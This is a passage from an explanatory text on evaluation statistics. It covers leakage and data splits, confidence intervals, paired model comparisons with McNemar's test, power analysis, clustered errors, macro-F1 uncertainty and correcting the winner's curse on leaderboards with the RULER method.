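*Leakage* occurs when information about the test items reaches a model during development. Near-duplicates are a common cause. Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, studied the task of assigning product codes to short purchase descriptions, using 1.26 million records from two US states. Organisations buy the same things repeatedly, so after a random split, about 61% of the test descriptions had a match in the training data. On the California records, a simple word-based classifier was right on 56.0% of the repeated descriptions and 31.9% of the new ones.

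Reviewers at three organisations where a system was deployed accepted 32.4% of its suggestions for comparable new descriptions. That is much closer to the lower figure, but each organisation used its own categories, so the two figures may be close partly by chance.

Leakage also affected the comparison between models. On one of the two data sets, the random split showed no clear difference between a fine-tuned language model and a method that copies the label of the most similar training text. Copying works very well when the same text is in the training data. Splits by description, time and supplier all put the language model ahead, by 2.3 to 3.6 points. *Refnd* (2026) reports that the order of two models reversed in predicting how well small proteins kill bacteria. Under a random split, predictions from a small neural network had a correlation of 0.664 with the measured values, compared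 with 0.599 for a linear model. When the researchers kept similar protein sequences on the same side of the split, the linear model was slightly ahead.

The effect is sometimes small. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested detectors of false answers on questions about scientists, with several questions per scientist. For one type of detector, keeping each scientist's questions together instead of splitting them at random changed the scores by only 0.6 points on one model and 2.5 on another.

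All of these systems were trained on labelled items. With a prompted model, information could leak only through the person who writes the prompt. Suppose a customer sends three messages about the same late parcel, and one of them leads staff to add "count late parcels as complaints" to the instructions. If the other two are in the Evaluate part, the model gets them right partly because staff have in effect seen them. This leak is probably much weaker than the ones above, but staff can easily prevent it by grouping the messages by customer before dividing them.

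Removing every duplicate would be a mistake, though. If a tenth of the inbox is the same automatic reply, the model will keep receiving that reply in use, and a test set without it would not represent the inbox. Gupta left repeated descriptions in the splits by time and supplier for this reason.

### Splits by time

A split by time resembles the company's situation, because the company develops its system on old messages and uses it on later ones. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), three models predicted whether people would click on an advertisement. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model scores a random clicked advertisement above a random unclicked one. At one starting date, a random split overstated the next day's AUC by about 0.014, but at another date it was off by less than 0.001. A single split by time therefore tests the models on only one later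 period, which may be unusually calm or difficult. At the first date, the overstatement was almost the same for all three models (0.0135, 0.0139 and 0.0141), so it would hardly have affected a choice between them.

In other fields the order does change. *TabReD* (2024) compared types of model on tabular data and found that their ranking differed between random and time-based splits. Methods based on decision trees did relatively better on random splits, possibly because they used information from the same period. *Time to Split* (2025) found that the ranking of product recommendation systems changed with the type of split on all but two data sets. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025) looked at the top three places among models that predict how far something will spread through a network. The winner changed on one data set. On three others the same model stayed first but the models in second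 and third place changed, which would not matter to someone who needs only one model.

### The dispute over random splits

Language researchers argued about which split to use well before people began choosing between prompts. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) objected to ranking systems on a single fixed split that everyone reuses. They used *Wall Street Journal* articles to retrain six taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, verb and so on. On the standard split they reproduced the published order, and every difference was statistically significant. The Stanford tagger beat another tagger, LAPOS, by 97.35% to 97.22% on that split. Across 20 random splits, however, it was significantly better than LAPOS on only one and worse on two. On a relabelled version of the articles, it was worse on 14.

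The other four pairs of taggers ranked next to each other still differed significantly on at least 19 of the 20 splits of the original articles. The unstable result was for two taggers that were 0.13 points apart. Gorman and Bedrick recommended random splits as an additional check on claims that a new system is the best.

In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) replied that random splits give estimates that are too optimistic. On seven tasks, they compared scores from several kinds of split with scores on new samples, such as articles from another news agency or tweets from a later day. Their adversarial splits held out groups of similar texts, chosen to differ as much as possible from the training texts. The table shows five of the tasks. Each figure is the share of a random guesser's errors that the model avoided.

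| Task | Random split | Adversarial split | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Identifying a word in a sentence | 0.527 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits overestimated performance on the new sample in all seven tasks. Adversarial splits came closer on average, but they still overestimated it in four tasks and clearly underestimated it for emojis. These results are strong evidence about scores but much weaker evidence about how models rank, because Søgaard and colleagues used one model for most tasks. Their only example of a reversal compares a tagger with and without a final layer that coordinates the labels of neighbouring words. Adding the layer raised the score on random splits (from 0.952 to 0.962)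 but lowered it slightly on the new sample (from 0.930 to 0.927).

The two papers partly address different questions. Gorman and Bedrick asked which tagger is better on more *Wall Street Journal* text, while Søgaard and colleagues asked how well a tagger trained on the *Journal* would do on reports from the Xinhua agency. A random split of *Journal* articles can provide evidence about the first question but not the second, because it contains no Xinhua reports.

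*The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (Liu and Dorr, 2024) measured models' scores and their order separately. Four models in 19 languages divided words into meaningful parts, such as "avocados" into "avocado" and "s". For each language, Liu and Dorr set some words aside as new data, then split the rest into training and evaluation parts, either at random or adversarially. When the new words were drawn at random, random splits predicted the scores almost exactly. When the new words were chosen to be unlike the others, random splits overstated the scores by an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and adversarial splits by 0.09.

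The type of split made little difference to the models' order. With randomly drawn new words, the models kept their order in 91.5% of cases after a random split and 90.3% after an adversarial one. With dissimilar new words, the figures were 78.7% and 75.8%. Changing the new data therefore reduced agreement by 13 to 14 percentage points, and changing the split by only one to three. Liu and Dorr treated the two most common orders as the same because two models were nearly tied. The best model also usually had a large lead. Close competitors such as A and B would presumably swap places more often.

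### Adversarial splits as stress tests

Adversarial splits are now easy to make. *Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) presents a software library with 31 ways of dividing a data set. Compared with a random split, the adversarial methods lowered a simple classifier's accuracy by up to 36.1 points on five text classification tasks, while stratifying by class changed it by at most 0.5 points.

The size of the drop depends heavily on the splitting method. On a set of film reviews, it ranged from 0 to 29 points. One method that caused no drop produced two parts that a program could tell apart almost perfectly, but they differed mainly in sentence length, and the classifier was about equally accurate on short and long sentences. An adversarial score therefore predicts accuracy in use poorly, because the differences created by the split may not match how the real data will change.

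An adversarial split can show that one model is more fragile than another. Larson and Shah trained two models to classify scanned documents. LayoutLMv3, which uses the text, layout and image of a page, led ResNet-50, which uses only the image, by 4.3 points on a random split. LayoutLMv3 stayed ahead on two adversarial splits, where its lead grew to between 12 and 14 points. The gap may have grown partly because these splits separated pages by appearance, which is likely to be hardest for a model that uses only the image.

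The most informative way to divide the company's 200 messages is probably to keep each customer's messages together in one part and reserve the latest 60 or so messages for the final score. But with 60 messages, the company can detect only a large change. Even if A's accuracy were the same in both periods, the difference between its scores on the earlier 140 messages and the latest 60 would have a standard error of 5.7 points, so a drop of less than about 11 points could easily be chance. And if all 200 messages arrived in March, the final score would measure accuracy only in late March, which may be a poor guide to accuracy in December.

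## Comparing two models on a few hundred items

Suppose staff chose the prompts for A and B using other messages, so all 200 labelled texts can be used to compare the two models. A is right on 84% and B on 81%. To see how far to trust A's lead, the company needs a confidence interval around the difference between the scores, rather than one around each score.

### An interval for one score

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that should capture the true score in 95% of repeated draws of test items. The share of intervals that actually capture it is the procedure's *coverage*. The textbook procedure relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a roughly normal, bell-shaped distribution:

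$$\hat\mu \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)}{n}}.$$

For A this gives 84% plus or minus 5.1 points, or 78.9% to 89.1%. For B it gives 75.6% to 86.4%.

The formula works badly for scores near 0% or 100%, especially on small test sets. One reason is that no model can score above 100%, so the distribution of scores near the top is lopsided. The other is that the formula estimates the spread from the observed score, so a lucky result near the top makes the interval too narrow as well as too high. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 95%, tested on 100 items, will make two mistakes or fewer about 12% of the time. With two mistakes, the interval runs from 95.3% to 100.7%, which misses the true accuracy and includes impossible scores. Across repeated tests of this model, the interval would contain the true accuracy about 88% of the time, compared with about 94% for a model with a true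 accuracy of 84% tested on 200 items.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested confidence intervals on simulated test results. In each of five runs, they drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0% and 100%, and for each one generated 200 test sets at each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). At 100 items, the 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with smaller sets they contained it even less often. That average combines severe shortfalls for true accuracies near 0% and 100% with milder ones in between. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the test items with replacement, also contained the true accuracy less than 95% of the time.

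They recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval contains every true score $\mu$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from $\mu$ instead of from the observed score. With $z = 1.96$, solving for $\mu$ gives

$$\frac{\hat\mu + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm \frac{z}{2n}\sqrt{4n\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)+z^2}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The Bayesian alternative first treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $k$ right answers out of $n$, the distribution over accuracies is Beta$(k+1,\ n-k+1)$, and the 95% interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile.

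The table compares the three methods on A's score and on two possible results for the 12 complaints in the Evaluate part described earlier.

| Result | Normal | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168 of 200 right | 78.9–89.1% | 78.3–88.4% | 78.3–88.4% |
| 11 of 12 right | 76.0–107.3% | 64.6–98.5% | 64.0–98.1% |
| 12 of 12 right | 100–100% | 75.8–100% | 75.3–99.8% |

The simulation favoured the Bayesian intervals because it drew accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. The Wilson intervals also did well, without this advantage. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution, Bayesian coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the normal formula.

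There is a reasonable case for the normal approximation. Miller recommends it for tests with many questions and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers it sound above about 100 items. Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works when its assumptions hold, and deliberately name no cutoff, but they see little reason to risk it when the alternatives are as easy to use. For A's overall score the choice hardly matters, since the intervals differ by less than a point. The normal formula also extends easily to differences, repeated runs and related items. The company can safely use it for overall scores in the eighties on 200 texts, but Wilson is the better choice for a score near 100% or for a subgroup of a dozen texts.

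### Comparing A and B text by text

Both models answered the same 200 texts, so the company can compare them on each one. Call the number of texts that only A got right $b$ and the number that only B got right $c$. A's lead is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}.$$

With $b = 16$ and $c = 10$, the lead is 3 points and the standard error is 2.54 points, so the 95% interval is 3 plus or minus 5.0, or −2 to 8 points. If the company ignored the pairing and combined the two separate standard errors, as it would for models tested on different texts, the margin of error would be 7.4 points.

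Pairing helps because the models tend to get the same texts wrong. If the 200 texts happen to be difficult, both scores fall and the difference between them changes less. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance, since it takes no extra labels. It requires each model's answer for every text, so the company should keep those as well as the totals.

*McNemar's test* uses only the discordant items, the texts that exactly one model got right. If A and B were equally accurate, each of those 26 texts would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 10, in either direction, is

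$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{26}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{26} \approx 0.33.$$

Two equally accurate models that disagreed on 26 texts would produce a gap this large about a third of the time. For the p-value to fall below the usual 0.05 threshold, A would have to win at least 19 to 7, a lead of six points.

This exact version of the test is too conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often several versions would find a significant difference between two equal proportions, in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At the 5% threshold, the exact test's average rate was only 2.0%. They recommend the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. The simplest version, which treats $(b-c)/\sqrt{b+c}$ as normally distributed,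 exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never 5.4%. For A and B, the mid-p value is 0.25 and the normal version gives 0.24, so all three versions lead to the same conclusion.

Specialists disagree about how to calculate intervals for small paired samples. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two sets of answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations with 15 to 100 items. Arawjo preferred a simpler method by Bonett and Price because it had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives. The Bonett–Price method adds one to each discordant count and two to $n$, then applies the ordinary paired formula. Arawjo also found that the Bayesian method deteriorates above about 125 items, which is a reason not to use it here. The Bonett–Price interval for A's lead is −2.1 to 8.1 points,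 almost the same as the ordinary one.

### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

People often draw an error bar around each model's score and call the models tied if the bars overlap. Arawjo lists this among common practices that don't answer the question. The bars for A and B stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores exceeds the sum of their margins, 5.1 + 5.4 = 10.5 points, while a paired comparison needs a gap of only about 5 points to tell the models apart.

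If A had won the discordant texts by 21 to 5 and still scored 84%, B would have scored 76%. Their intervals would overlap, since B's would reach up to 81.9% and A's would start at 78.9%. Yet the exact McNemar p-value would be about 0.003, which is strong evidence that A is better. Checking whether intervals overlap can therefore miss a real difference, though a gap between them does show one.

If a table of results gives only each model's accuracy and the number of items, a reader can compare the lead with the margin of error on *one* of the scores. Wang examined over 100,000 pairs of language models and found that, on most benchmarks, the standard error of the paired difference was close to that of a single model's score. A and B fit this pattern, with standard errors of 2.54 points for the difference and 2.59 for A's score. This shortcut would be too cautious for two nearly identical configurations,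 such as one model with two similar prompts, because they will disagree on very few items.

### How many items a three-point gap requires

The *power* of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. For a 5% threshold and 80% power, the number of items needed is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the true gap and $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the item-by-item difference. For A and B that variance is 0.1291, so detecting a true gap of three points would take about 1,130 texts. Miller gets a similar figure, 969, from an invented example with a variance of 1/9.

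The variance depends mainly on how often exactly one model is right, which is called the discordance rate. The table shows how many items are needed at three discordance rates.

| True gap | 8% discordant | 13% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,560 | 2,540 | 3,920 |
| 3 points | 690 | 1,130 | 1,740 |
| 5 points | 240 | 400 | 620 |

With only two possible labels, the discordance rate is how often the models' answers differ. Staff can therefore estimate it from unlabelled messages and use the formula to decide how many messages to label.

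With only 200 texts, the company would have about a 22% chance of detecting a true three-point gap. The gap would have to be about seven points for that chance to reach 80%. But if A is three points better, it still has an 88% chance of scoring higher on the test set. The set is therefore useful for choosing between the models, though far too small to establish a three-point lead. A significant result would require an observed lead for A of about five points or more, which would overstate a true gap of three.

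Much larger tests have the same problem with smaller gaps. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) checked 40 pairwise comparisons on an older public leaderboard. In 11 of them, the test was too small to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. These 11 included all seven comparisons with gaps of two points or less and none with gaps above five points. On one test with 10,042 items, two models differed by 0.46 points. The normal version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact version gave 0.054, so whether the gap was significant at the 5% level depended on the version used.

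Kotawala also describes an easy mistake in planning. Several popular calculators give the number of items per group for two independent groups, and people may try to adjust it for pairing by multiplying by one minus the correlation between the models' results. In Kotawala's example, with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 items when the right answer is 1,028. The shortcut corrects for the correlation but leaves out the second model's variance. The formula above avoids this by using the variance of the difference.

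### No significant difference is not a tie

A p-value of 0.33 does not show that A and B are equally good. The interval from −2 to 8 points includes zero, but it also includes a six-point lead for A, which the company would probably care about. Kotawala likewise notes that models separated by a small leaderboard gap may still differ, even if the test is too small to resolve that gap.

Showing that two models are practically equal is at least as hard as showing that they differ. The company first has to decide how large a gap it would ignore, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. With a limit of two points and the same rate of discordance, it would need about 1,250 texts, even if the two models tied exactly on them.

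The data do favour A somewhat. Bowyer and colleagues point out that a Bayesian analysis, unlike a p-value, can estimate the probability that one model is better. If the company starts with no view about how the discordant texts will split, the 16-to-10 result gives a probability of about 88% that A is more accurate on texts like these. Using the two separate Beta distributions, which ignores the pairing, gives only 78%. Both figures are somewhat too favourable to A because they treat A and B as the only candidates, when A was selected as the best of six.

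### When the same model gives different answers

The formulas so far take one answer per text and do not separate run-to-run randomness from the variation between texts. Miller's formula does. If each model answers every text $K$ times and the company averages the results for each text, the variance of the lead is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{K}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the run-to-run variances of a single answer from each model, and $\omega^2$ is the variance across texts of the *expected* difference between the models. More runs shrink the second term towards zero, but only more texts shrink the first.

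Suppose half of the variance in A's lead came from run-to-run randomness. Averaging five runs would reduce the standard error from 2.54 to 1.97 points, but no number of runs could reduce it below 1.80. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions and much noisier answers, using ten runs instead of one reduces the smallest gap detectable with 80% power from about 13 points to 7.5.

Wang found that when similar models are compared, results usually vary more from run to run than with the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two typical models with about 50% accuracy had to reach a minimum size to be significant.

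| Comparison | One answer per problem | Averaged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2–4 points |

The gain for sorting customer messages is probably smaller. Wang's data come mainly from tasks such as programming and mathematics, where a model writes a long answer and can go wrong at many points. The company can check by running each model twice and counting how many labels change. If only two or three change, the effort would be better spent on more texts.

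Repeated runs can also create false confidence. If A gives identical answers in five runs, it will score 84% every time, but the standard error from the choice of texts will still be 2.6 points. The 1,000 answers from five runs on 200 texts are weaker evidence than answers on 1,000 different texts. Miller recommends averaging each item's scores across runs, then calculating the standard error across items.

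Miller advises against lowering the temperature only to reduce noise, because it can turn run-to-run noise, which the company could average away, into differences between items, which it cannot. In Miller's example of evenly spread chances of a right answer, now with true/false questions, a model at temperature zero always gets half of the questions right and the other half wrong. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang saw a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At a temperature of 0.8 most of the noise was run-to-run, and at 0.2 most came from the choice of questions, but the total stayed about the same. If the company will use the model at temperature zero, though, it should test the model at that temperature.

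### Messages that come in groups

All the formulas above assume that the items are independent. If one customer sends five messages about the same late parcel, a model that misreads one may well misread the others. The five messages then provide less evidence than five from different customers, and the usual standard error is too small.

Miller corrects for this with *clustered standard errors*, which add up the deviations from the average within each group before squaring them:

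$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(Y_i-\hat\mu)\Big)^2}.$$

Here $Y_i$ is the result on item $i$, $\hat\mu$ is the average over all items, and $c$ runs over the groups. When results within a group tend to be similar, their deviations from the average add up instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows. To compare A and B, the company would replace each $Y_i$ with the difference between the two models' results on item $i$ (+1, 0 or −1).

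Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. If the company's 200 messages came from 100 customers who sent two each, the correction would raise the standard error of A's lead from 2.54 points to at most 3.59, which it would reach if both messages from each customer always gave the same result.

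When groups have average size $m$ and the differences within a group have correlation $r$, the variance grows by a factor of about $1 + (m-1)r$, so even a weak correlation matters in large groups. Kotawala applied this to ten leading models on MMLU-Pro, a test with about 860 questions in each of 14 subjects. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, the correlation was only 0.036, but the variance grew by a factor of 31.5. The number of questions needed to detect their 6.6-point gap with 80% power rose from 432 to 13,621, which is more than the test contains.

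That correction suits a claim about how the models would compare on other subjects. If new questions will come from the same 14 subjects in the same proportions, the subjects are strata, and treating them as a random sample overstates the uncertainty. The correction does suit messages grouped by customer, because some of next month's messages will come from new customers.

Clustered standard errors also need a fair number of groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the corrected intervals were still too narrow on small test sets, and only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each group had the right coverage. This should be a minor problem with 100 customers but could be serious with eight.

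### Macro-F1 and rare classes

Accuracy is a simple average over items, but many classification projects report F1, which isn't. For one class, *precision* is the share of items the model puts in the class that belong there, and *recall* is the share of items in the class that it finds. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the items correctly put in the class, $FP$ those wrongly put there, and $FN$ those missed. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

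| | F1, complaints | F1, other texts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.750 |
| Model B | 0.612 | 0.874 | 0.743 |

B is slightly ahead on complaints, and A's overall lead shrinks from 3 points of accuracy to 0.7 points of macro-F1. The uncertainty in this paired difference also grows, to plus or minus 6.7 points by the delta method, which approximates a complicated measure by a straight line near the observed result. More than half of the variance comes from the eight complaints that only one model found.

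Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, give an example with 100 items in three classes, with seven items in the rarest. The classifier finds two of the seven, and its macro-F1 is 0.689. Finding one more would raise its accuracy by one point and its macro-F1 by about four. In their simulations with two rare classes, each 10% of the items, the delta-method 95% intervals had the following coverage.

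| Test items | Coverage of the 95% interval for macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| 25 | 79.0% |
| 50 | 86.4% |
| 100 | 91.4% |
| 500 | 94.4% |

With three equally common classes, coverage was already 93.8% at 100 items, so the number of items in the rarest class matters more than the total. The company's 40 complaints are probably enough, but a class with four examples would be too small.

The bootstrap works for almost any measure without a special formula. The company draws 200 texts from its 200 with replacement, keeping each text's label and both models' answers together, and calculates the difference in macro-F1. It repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. If staff fixed the number of complaints in advance, each redraw should contain that same number. If the texts are grouped by customer, the company should draw customers instead, including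 all of a customer's texts each time that customer is drawn.

Redrawing cannot supply rare cases that the test set lacks. If the test set contains three complaints about billing and A gets all three right, A will get every billing complaint right in every redraw. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for F1 were systematically too narrow on test sets of 100 items or fewer. They recommend a Bayesian interval, which adds one to each of the four counts of right and wrong answers and draws many plausible sets of proportions from the resulting Dirichlet distribution (the extension of the Beta to more than two outcomes). F1 is then calculated for each set. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* instead treats the number of items in the class as fixed and models hits and false alarms separately, which suits a test set where staff chose the number of complaints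 beforehand.

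## Ranking many models and correcting the winner's score

Because the company kept the highest-scoring of six models, A's score is probably too high (the winner's curse), even if staff drew the texts at random and labelled every one correctly.

### How luck inflates the top score

Suppose all six models have a true accuracy of 82%. On 200 texts, each score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.82 \times 0.18/200}$, or 2.7 points, so some models will score above 82% by luck and others below. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the six scores, which the company reports, is on average 1.27 standard errors above the true accuracy. The winner's expected score is then 85.4%, which is 3.4 points too high.

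In practice the errors are not independent, because all six models answer the same texts. The error of model $j$ can be split into two parts:

$$\hat\mu_j - \mu = s\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,C + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,E_j\right).$$

Here $s$ is the standard error of one score and $\rho$ is the correlation between two models' errors. $C$ is the luck that all the models share, such as an easy batch of texts, and $E_j$ is the luck of model $j$ alone. Both have mean zero and variance one. Shared luck moves every score by the same amount, so it has no effect on which model comes first, and it averages out to zero over many test sets. Selection exploits only the individual luck, which gives

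$$\text{expected excess} = e_J\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}},$$

where $e_J$ is the expected highest of $J$ independent standard normal values (0.56 for two models, 1.27 for six and 2.51 for a hundred). With a correlation of 0.5, the excess for six models falls from 3.4 to 2.4 points. A and B have a correlation of about 0.55 on the company's texts, so the lower figure is the more realistic one. If the models gave identical answers, the correlation would be 1 and there would be no luck to select.

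The table shows the expected excess in points when all the models truly score 82% and their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

| Models compared | 50 texts | 200 texts | 800 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 2.4 |

The excess is a multiple of the standard error, so it shrinks with the square root of $n$, and halving it takes four times as many texts. It grows slowly with the number of models, only doubling when the number goes from six to a hundred.

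If six models all had a true accuracy of 82%, the best of them would score 84.4% on average, slightly above A's 84%. The top model would lead second place by an average of 1.2 points, although neither would be better.

A, the top scorer, is still the best choice when the company has no other information and every score is about equally uncertain, but promising the manager 84% would be a mistake.

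The excess is largest when the models are close, because chance then has more influence on which one scores highest. Xu and colleagues simulated two models with independent errors on 500 tasks. When the true scores were 50.0% and 50.5%, the worse model won 43% of the time, and the winner's score was about 1.2 points too high. When the gap was ten points, the better model nearly always won and the excess was less than 0.01 points.

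### Estimating the excess with RULER

The formula above needs a correlation and assumes equal models. Xu and colleagues propose a method, RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report), that estimates the excess from the results themselves. It works as follows:

1. Put the results in a table with one row for each of the $N$ tasks and one column for each model.
2. Draw $m$ rows at random with replacement, where $m$ is $N^{0.9}$ rounded down (117 rows for 200 texts, 268 for 500). Drawing whole rows preserves the correlation between the models.
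3. Rank the models on the drawn rows. For each position, record how far the model in that position scored above its own score on the full set.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, average the results for each position, and multiply by $\sqrt{m/N}$ because a smaller draw is noisier than the full set.
5. Subtract the result from the score in that position on the real leaderboard.

For position $k$, with $B$ draws, the adjustment is

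$$\hat b(k) = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\hat\mu^{(b)}_{(k)} - \hat\mu_{(k)}\right),$$

where $\hat\mu^{(b)}_{(k)}$ is the score in draw $b$ of the model that came $k$th in that draw, and $\hat\mu_{(k)}$ is the same model's score on all $N$ tasks. The adjustment belongs to the position and not to any particular model. Near the bottom of a group of similar models it tends to be negative, since those scores are too low on average.

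Drawing fewer than $N$ rows helps when models are nearly tied. Two equal models will differ by a point or two on the real test set by luck. An ordinary bootstrap draws $N$ rows, and the noise in a draw of that size is only about as large as the accidental gap, so the luckier model comes out ahead in too many draws. In a smaller draw the noise is larger relative to the gap, and the two models swap places more often, as equal models should.

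For A and B alone, a normal approximation to this procedure gives an adjustment of about 0.7 points, which lowers A's score from 84% to 83.3%. The adjustment would be larger if any of the other four models also scored close to A.

To show how uncertain the order is, RULER counts how often each model lands in each position across the same draws. A would come first in about 82% of the draws and B in about 18%. A model's *rank interval* runs from the position where its cumulative share of the draws reaches 10% to where it reaches 90%, so it covers at least 80% of the draws. For both A and B, the interval covers positions 1 and 2.

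To form *tiers*, RULER goes down the leaderboard from the top and adds each model to the current tier as long as all the intervals in the tier share at least one position. A model that would break this rule starts a new tier. Requiring a shared position prevents a long chain of overlaps from grouping clearly different models.

RULER allows any correlation between models on the same task, but it assumes that the list of models is fixed and that the tasks are independent draws from one population. The proof that the adjustment removes the main part of the excess also assumes that models fall into groups with exactly equal true scores and clear gaps between groups. Xu and colleagues call this an idealisation. Two models in the same tier may still differ, because sharing a tier means only that the test did not separate them.

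### What RULER found on public leaderboards

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix 500 real software problems. Xu and colleagues analysed 173 entries from early 2026. Two tied for first place at 79.2%, and RULER lowered both by 0.90 points, to 78.3%. Because they tied, the 0.90 points is the average of the adjustments for first and second place. The adjustment for first place alone is 1.12 points.

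The order at the top was much less certain than it looks from the scores. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws. The third-place entry, which had solved two fewer problems, came first in 26.4%. Thirteen entries shared the leading tier. During 2025 the record on this benchmark rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

The table shows five of the 14 benchmarks they examined.

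| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjusted | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| WildBench (open-ended requests) | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

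The two benchmarks with 50 tasks had the largest adjustments, 3.07 and 3.86 points. The Telecom adjustment is small because one model was well ahead, so luck had little influence on which model came first. Several models shared the top tier on 12 of the 14 benchmarks.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks into two halves, 200 times. They ranked the models and calculated the adjustment on one half, then scored them on the other. Without the adjustment, the winner's scores on the two halves differed by an average of 2.38 points across the benchmarks. The adjustment reduced this difference to 0.73 points. The winner's score is more inflated here than on the full leaderboards because each half has only half the tasks.

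Results on individual benchmarks were less even. On SWE-bench Verified, the average error fell from 1.96 to 0.18 points. On LiveBench instruction following, with 25 tasks in each half, it fell from 7.8 to 3.2, leaving much of the excess. On Tau2 Airline, the adjustment left the winner's score 1.6 points too low. With only a few dozen tasks, the size of the adjustment is uncertain.

Removing the average excess also does not remove ordinary sampling error. In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, RULER cut the winner's average excess from 1.41 to 0.21 points, but the typical error in a winning score (the root mean squared error) fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. An ordinary bootstrap left an average excess of 0.46 points. Repeatedly splitting the tasks in half and rescaling the result left an average excess of only 0.06 points, but the corrected score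 varied more between test sets, so its typical error was 1.64 points.

RULER's results depend on some of its settings. Widening the rank intervals from 80% to 99% of the draws expands the leading tier on SWE-bench Verified from 13 entries to 29, so the number 13 is partly a matter of convention. The results also depend on whether tasks are treated as independent. When Xu and colleagues let all the problems from one software project shift together, the adjustment hardly changed but the leading tier shrank to four. A similar change on Tau2 Telecom raised the adjustment from 0.18 to 1.05 points, though that estimate is rough because there were only three groups of tasks.

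RULER can also adjust a score that needs no adjustment. In the simulation with a ten-point gap, it subtracted an average of 0.18 points when the real excess was almost zero. It also corrects only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for different answers on a second run, leaked test items or developers who publish only their best result.

The method can be used to choose the size of a test. If the expected excess is $\delta/\sqrt{N}$, keeping it below $\varepsilon$ takes about $(\delta/\varepsilon)^2$ items. For the six identical models with a correlation of 0.5, $\delta$ is about 34 points, so the company would need about 1,200 texts to reduce the expected excess to one point. Scoring the winner on a fresh batch of texts would take much less work.

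### Reading published stability tests

As a simpler check, many benchmark papers rank the models again on a random part of the test set and report how closely the new ranking matches the original. The result depends heavily on how large that part is.

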